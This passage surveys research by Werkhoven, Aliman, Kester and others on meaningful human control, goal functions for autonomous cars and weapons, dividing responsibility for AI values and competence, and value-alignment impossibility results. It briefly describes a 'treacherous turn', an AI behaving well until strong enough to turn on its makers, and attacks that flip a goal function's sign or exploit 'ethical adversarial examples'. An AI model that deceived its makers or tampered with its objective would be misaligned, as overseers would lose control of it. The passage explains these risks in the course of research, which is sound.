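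Goal functions also satisfy tracing only in part. A published function shows who chose the scores, but those people may not understand how the machine will act on them. The engineers may understand this and still feel that someone else is responsible for the values, which is the same gap as in the weapon example. Elands and colleagues proposed measures that would narrow this gap. A commander could ask the system what it would do in hypothetical situations, and could approve or veto its plan. But they also proposed holding anyone who overrides the machine accountable for departing from the limits set in advance. This might discourage a commander from stepping in when the goal function is wrong, even though tracking requires the system to respond to new reasons like the commander's.

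Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also considered measures outside the machine, such as driver training and separate lanes for autonomous vehicles. Separate lanes reduce the combinatorial explosion by removing conditions. Removing five of the 20 conditions in the earlier example would leave 32,768 situations instead of more than a million.

Neither approach guarantees good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions for meaningful human control, and a goal function can contain terrible values. Meaningful human control is valuable because it makes someone responsible for the result, but people still have to decide what the machine should do.

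### Putting control into practice

Seven years later, Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at TU Delft, wrote in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that engineers still lacked clear guidance on how to apply the concept. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared related concepts, and derived principles and a general framework from them.

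The framework places people and parts of a system by how close they are to the machine's operation. In driving, society and regulators are distant and influence why a car behaves as it does, while the driver is close and influences how it behaves from moment to moment. Calvert criticised an earlier weapons framework for considering only the operator and not others who affect the system.

A goal function fits well at the far end of this scale, since legislators could change a car's behaviour by changing the weights. It helps much less when a driver must suddenly take over, because training and a good interface matter more then. Werkhoven's third challenge covers some of this, so the 2018 paper as a whole fits Calvert's framework better than the goal function alone.

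The evidence for both proposals is still mostly conceptual. Calvert built the framework from existing literature, and Elands and colleagues wrote that the claimed benefits of goal functions had not yet been validated. They planned experiments on how people make choices as a first step towards finding the scores.

The need for a goal function also depends on the machine. Most surgical robots, as Calvert noted, copy the surgeon's hand movements directly, so the surgeon remains in control and responsible. Such a robot makes few choices of its own that a goal function could guide, and designing it raises problems much closer to those Werkhoven had studied before 2018.

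## The proposal to divide responsibility for what AI systems do

Someone has to be responsible for the scores in a goal function. In 2019 Werkhoven co-wrote a paper, with his doctoral student Nadisha-Marie Aliman as lead author, that makes different parties responsible for choosing a machine's values and for making the machine competent.

### Aliman's doctorate

Aliman completed a doctorate at Utrecht in 2020 with the thesis *Hybrid Cognitive-Affective Strategies for AI Safety*. According to Utrecht University's announcement of the PhD defence, the supervisors were Werkhoven, who sat on TNO's executive board that year, and Judith Masthoff. The thesis is theoretical and uses the autonomous car as its detailed case. It considers people and machines together, treats emotion as part of all human thinking, and covers both accidents and deliberate misuse of AI.

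Aliman also published with Kester during these years, and several of the ideas below, including the ethical theory behind the scores, come from papers by the two of them alone. Supervising a thesis does not make its ideas the supervisor's, so the safest guide to Werkhoven's part is each paper's author list, although it doesn't show who contributed which idea to a shared paper.

### Values on one axis, ability on the other

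In 2019, Aliman, Kester, Werkhoven and Roman Yampolskiy contributed *Orthogonality-Based Disentanglement of Responsibilities for Ethical Intelligent Systems* to a conference in Shenzhen on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle any kind of task. Yampolskiy, a researcher at the University of Louisville, had earlier classified the ways in which AI can become dangerous. The paper addresses two problems together. The value alignment problem is how to build AI systems whose goals agree with human values, and the control problem is how to build AI systems that will not harm people.

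"Orthogonality-based disentanglement" treats a system's problem-solving ability and its ethical ability as orthogonal, like two axes at right angles, so that one can change without the other. Ethical ability depends on human values that people have encoded in numbers. A route planner might become much better at predicting traffic and still send lorries past a hospital at night, because nobody gave noise a score. The name recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If Bostrom is right, machines will not automatically acquire good values as they become more capable, so people have to supply them.

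The most concrete division of roles is in the *Militaire Spectator* article by Elands and colleagues, which Werkhoven did not co-write. It cites the 2019 paper for separating ethical guidelines from the calculation of the best course of action. In the article's scheme, legislators define the ethical and legal goals. The government and the military authorities add goals and rules for a particular mission, and the commander turns these into a goal function for that mission. The manufacturer must verify that the system works properly before deployment, and the courts judge who is accountable for unlawful acts.

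A made-up example illustrates how the responsibilities come apart. A car can keep its speed, with an injury risk of 0.001 and no delay, or slow down, with a risk of 0.0001 and a delay of two minutes. Its goal function is

score = −(w × risk) − delay

where w is the number of minutes of delay that count as much as one injury.

| Weight | Keep speed | Slow down | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1,000 | −1 | −2.1 | keeps its speed |
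| w = 10,000 | −10 | −3 | slows down |

The weight w determines the decision, as it does for the car passing the stopped bus. Setting w is a value choice, because measuring the road cannot establish whether preventing an injury is worth 17 hours or a week of delay.

Suppose legislators have set w at 10,000, but the software wrongly estimates a risk of 0.0002 for keeping speed. Keeping speed then scores −2 against −3 for slowing down, so the car keeps its speed. A bystander could not tell this car from one with the lower weight. But the weight is what the legislators intended and the estimate is wrong, so the engineers are at fault. An investigator can find this out only if the car stores the weight and the estimate separately, which is probably the best practical argument for the proposal.

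*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes safety violations, which are technical failures, from ethical violations, which require a deliberate choice against moral norms. It criticises much of the literature on AI ethics for confusing the two. A privacy breach, for instance, may have ethical implications, but the system that allowed it failed to enforce its access controls rather than making an ethical choice.

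This division of responsibility is harder to maintain in a real car, because engineers have to decide how sure the software must be that a shape is a pedestrian before the car brakes. A low threshold causes needless stops and a high one causes injuries. Choosing the threshold is therefore also a trade-off between delay and risk, but it falls within the part of the system that engineers are responsible for. Unless legislators also set standards for such thresholds, engineers will continue to make value choices that nobody recognises as such.

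### What people "should want"

Aliman and colleagues wrote that an ethical goal function should ideally encode "what humans should want". In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester (2019) used the phrase to mean that a society picks a measure it cares about, such as well-being, and the framework helps identify what that society should want a machine to do to maximize that measure. This is a weaker claim than the phrase suggests on its own, which is that experts would correct everyone else's morals.

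They thought observing people's choices was not enough, because people are biased and often mispredict how much they will like a future situation. They suggested that people could experience simulated futures in virtual or augmented reality before scoring them. Virtual environments are Werkhoven's field, but he did not co-write the paper, which credits the suggestion to earlier work by Aliman and Kester.

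Because values and knowledge about the consequences of actions change, the 2019 proposal includes a "socio-technological feedback-loop", in which society keeps revising its goal functions. *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) compared these revisions to votes, which also take place at regular intervals. The right interval is not obvious, because machines act on outdated values if it is too long and manufacturers have no time to test the new weights if it is too short. Only people may make the changes, and Elands and colleagues insisted that a machine must never alter its own goal function.

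### Malice, mistakes and blame

The following year Werkhoven co-wrote *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, a paper with Aliman, Elands and five others on how to classify AI systems and their risks. The paper divides systems into two types. A Type II system can consciously consider what could happen, what could have happened and why, including what it could do itself. Every other system is Type I, and the paper puts all existing AI in this category.

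They extended Yampolskiy's classification of risks, which sorts dangers by cause and by whether they arise before or after a system goes into use. They agreed with Yampolskiy that the most important problem is people who build harmful AI on purpose. Sometimes, they noted, changing a sign in the system's objective is enough. If someone changed −(w × risk) to +(w × risk) in the example above, the car would seek out danger, and the more weight society had given to injuries, the more strongly it would do so. A goal function that legislators can easily update is also an obvious target for tampering.

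An attacker may be able to exploit a goal function without changing it. In their paper on requisite variety, Aliman and Kester pointed out that if the function leaves out something people care about, an attacker can look for situations that it scores wrongly. They called these situations "ethical adversarial examples".

The classification also affects blame. Some AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its makers. According to Aliman, Elands and colleagues, a Type I system cannot betray anyone, so behaviour that looks like treachery would result from bad design. They accepted that Type I systems could threaten humanity's existence, but warned that people may wrongly attribute intentions to the machine after a serious accident. Blaming the design fits the 2019 proposal because it keeps responsibility with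 people, but it does not make the behaviour easier to prevent.

They gave very different advice on Type II systems, recommending security teams and a legal framework against attacks on them, but also moral status and personhood for the systems.

### The AI safety paradox

Both the thesis and the 2020 paper contain what Aliman called the "AI safety paradox", the claim that control and value alignment are "conjugate requirements". The word "conjugate" seems to come from physics, where the more precisely a particle's position is fixed, the less precisely its momentum can be.

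The argument is that a Type II system would create new explanations and act on them. People could not control it with a goal function, because nobody can predict what it will discover, but it would understand enough for people and machines to develop shared values. A Type I system is easier to control but does not understand enough to model human morality. People therefore give it a goal function as a substitute for understanding, and the 2019 division of responsibility applies only to Type I systems.

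The paper calls this formulation metaphorical, and both halves are open to doubt. People create new knowledge all the time, yet it is safe to predict that a conscientious surgeon will not poison a patient, whatever the surgeon discovers. A system might also predict people's moral judgements accurately without consciously understanding them.

The claim that all AI is Type I dates from 2020, and AI has since become far more capable. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. These proofs do not settle whether all AI is still Type I, because the criterion is consciousness, and a correct proof does not show that the system that wrote it was conscious. The 2020 paper also states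 that even superintelligence would not necessarily make a system Type II.

Still, the claim that today's systems are Type I is harder to defend than it was. The paper's definition relies partly on the ability to ask "what if" questions and form hypotheses to answer them, which shows in behaviour. The paper assumes that a system with this ability in full would be conscious. Mathematical research seems to require at least some of it, though not the questions about oneself and others that the definition also covers. Anyone who still places today's systems in Type I has to explain what they lack, and an engineer cannot test for "consciousness" alone.

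### Can one formula hold a society's values?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a single objective function. His argument draws on population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a certain set of judgements that nearly everyone finds compelling.

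A simplified version uses made-up welfare scores, where anything above 0 is a life worth living, but 3 only barely so.

| Population | Comparison with the one above |
|---|---|
| A: 10 people at 100 | |
| B: 10 people at 101 and 990 at 1 | No worse: the ten gain, and the added lives are worth living |
| C: 1,000 people at 2 | No worse: the same total, shared equally |
| D: 1,000 people at 3 | Better: everyone has more |

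It follows that D is better than A. But many people are convinced that a population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which makes A at least as good as D, so the judgements form a cycle. A goal function gives each population one number, and A's number cannot be both lower than D's and at least as high, so any goal function has to violate at least one of these judgements.

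Eckersley proposed making the objective uncertain instead. A system might treat two outcomes as impossible to compare, or be 70% confident that one is better. Eckersley proved that at least two comparisons must be uncertain. If only the comparison between A and D were uncertain, the other three would still imply that D is better. When faced with an uncertain comparison, the system could do nothing or ask a person, but Eckersley conceded that none of the options is ideal.

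This objection is more serious for weapons or for systems that allocate medical care than for cars. Eckersley thought that dilemmas about whom a car should hit get too much attention, and that the trade-off between time saved and accident risk is a more fruitful question. The weight w expresses that trade-off. But a fixed weight is awkward because small time savings for enough drivers can outweigh injuries. At w = 10,000, saving a million drivers one minute each outweighs 99 extra injuries, and a higher w only increases the number of drivers needed.

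Aliman and Kester replied with a framework they called augmented utilitarianism. Classical utilitarianism scores only the outcome, written U(s′). They argued that people also judge who acted, what they did and whom it affected, and that judgements differ between people and cultures. Their goal function is therefore

U<sub>x</sub>(s, a, s′)

where x is the person judging, s the starting situation, a the action and s′ the result.

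Someone may prefer a small, very happy population to a vast one whose lives are barely worth living, yet find it repugnant to get from the vast one to the small one through genocide. A formula that scores only outcomes cannot express the difference. Aliman and Kester concluded that the impossibility theorems do not apply to their version, because it ranks populations only in light of who is judging them and how the change comes about. They used the same reasoning against Yampolskiy's example of a machine that has the goal of making all people happy and kills everyone, since nobody is then unhappy. People today would score that transition very low.

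The richer formula better describes what people care about, but it does not fully answer Eckersley's argument. If equally harmless policies led from the present to each of the four populations, the formula would still give each option a single number for any one person at any one moment, so that person's scores would have to violate one of the judgements. Aliman and Kester could respond that people's real reactions need not fit all the judgements, and that a goal function should model those reactions. That would mean giving up one of the judgements, which Eckersley had considered and thought irresponsible while there is no agreement on which to give up.

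Another practical difficulty is that x is one person and a society has millions. Aliman and Kester acknowledged that asking people to score every possible transition would not scale, and that goal functions can only be approximations. In *Moral programming*, they later presented their framework and Eckersley's as two ways around the theorems. Engineers could combine the two, and a goal function that scores whole transitions but defers to people where it is uncertain would probably be safer than one that always produces an answer. Werkhoven did not co-write any of these replies.

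### Do the axes separate in today's AI models?

Changing w in the example does not change the car's risk estimates. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on AI design, explains that this is possible in a system with a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks them, and a planner that uses both. The post distinguishes between being able to build a system for any goal and building one that can switch goals while it operates. Switching requires cleanly separable parts, and the 2019 proposal works best for systems that have them.

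The leading language models of 2025 and 2026 do not have such parts. Developers train a neural network on a huge amount of text and then train it further towards the behaviour they want, often guided by a written specification. Abilities and aims end up in the same billions of numbers, none of which is a w that a legislator could look up or change. According to a passage on the LessWrong forum's page for *orthogonality is expensive*, such models have a more limited kind of orthogonality, in which they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data. This covers most goals a person might have.

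Written specifications preserve some of the division of responsibility. People can read a specification and dispute its values, and a model that clearly departs from it has an engineering fault. But a specification uses words such as "harmful", which the model has to interpret. When a model behaves badly, it may be impossible to tell whether the text was too vague or the training failed to make the model follow it, whereas the car's investigator could compare two numbers.

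The companies that train these models usually write the specifications too, so one party is responsible for both axes. Elands and colleagues had objected to the same arrangement in conventional systems, where manufacturers and their programmers, rather than legislators, choose the objectives. A legislature could write the specifications without any change in the technology, but it would still depend on the company's training to put them into effect.

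### Later work at TNO

Werkhoven returned to the subject in February 2023, a month after leaving TNO's executive board. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven wrote *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023) for the first global summit on responsible military AI, which the Dutch government hosted. They expanded the feedback loop into four nested loops, for governance, design, configuration and operation. Each larger loop sets limits for the smaller ones, and experience in operation can prompt revisions at any level.

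A team of legislators, lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and others would assess the risks of one system in one context. It would make the relevant values explicit, which is the legislator's responsibility according to the position paper. It would also decide whether the system needs a mathematical "harm model", since simple rules may be enough for a predictable system such as the Goalkeeper, a gun that defends Dutch navy ships at close range. The team would then test the system and repeat the process periodically.

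The position paper's main example is a military compound under attack by small armed drones as refugees approach. The commander loses the video feed that shows where the refugees are and switches the defence system to automatic. The system will not attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. Under the proposal, a person must take over if the goal function and world model do not cover a situation. That is little help here, because the commander switched to automatic when she could no longer see what was happening.

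They acknowledged that no established body exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should, and that the method was "still heavily under research". TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* makes a stronger claim, that a moral model would let a car calculate the right behaviour "in every imaginable situation". The position paper is more believable on this point because it treats every moral model as an approximation.

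The position paper does not cite the 2019 paper. Both include the feedback loop and Werkhoven is an author of both, so some continuity is very likely, although the loop appears to have originated with Aliman and Kester.

The link to TNO's most recent work is weaker. *TNO ontwikkelt meetinstrument om verantwoord gedrag van AI te controleren* (Engineers Online, November 2026) reported that TNO was developing an instrument to show how far AI systems keep to preset values, such as privacy and safety, in practice. It could be especially useful for language models because it would measure behaviour without needing a readable goal function. Werkhoven had retired a year earlier, and the similar subject is not evidence that the instrument derives from his papers.
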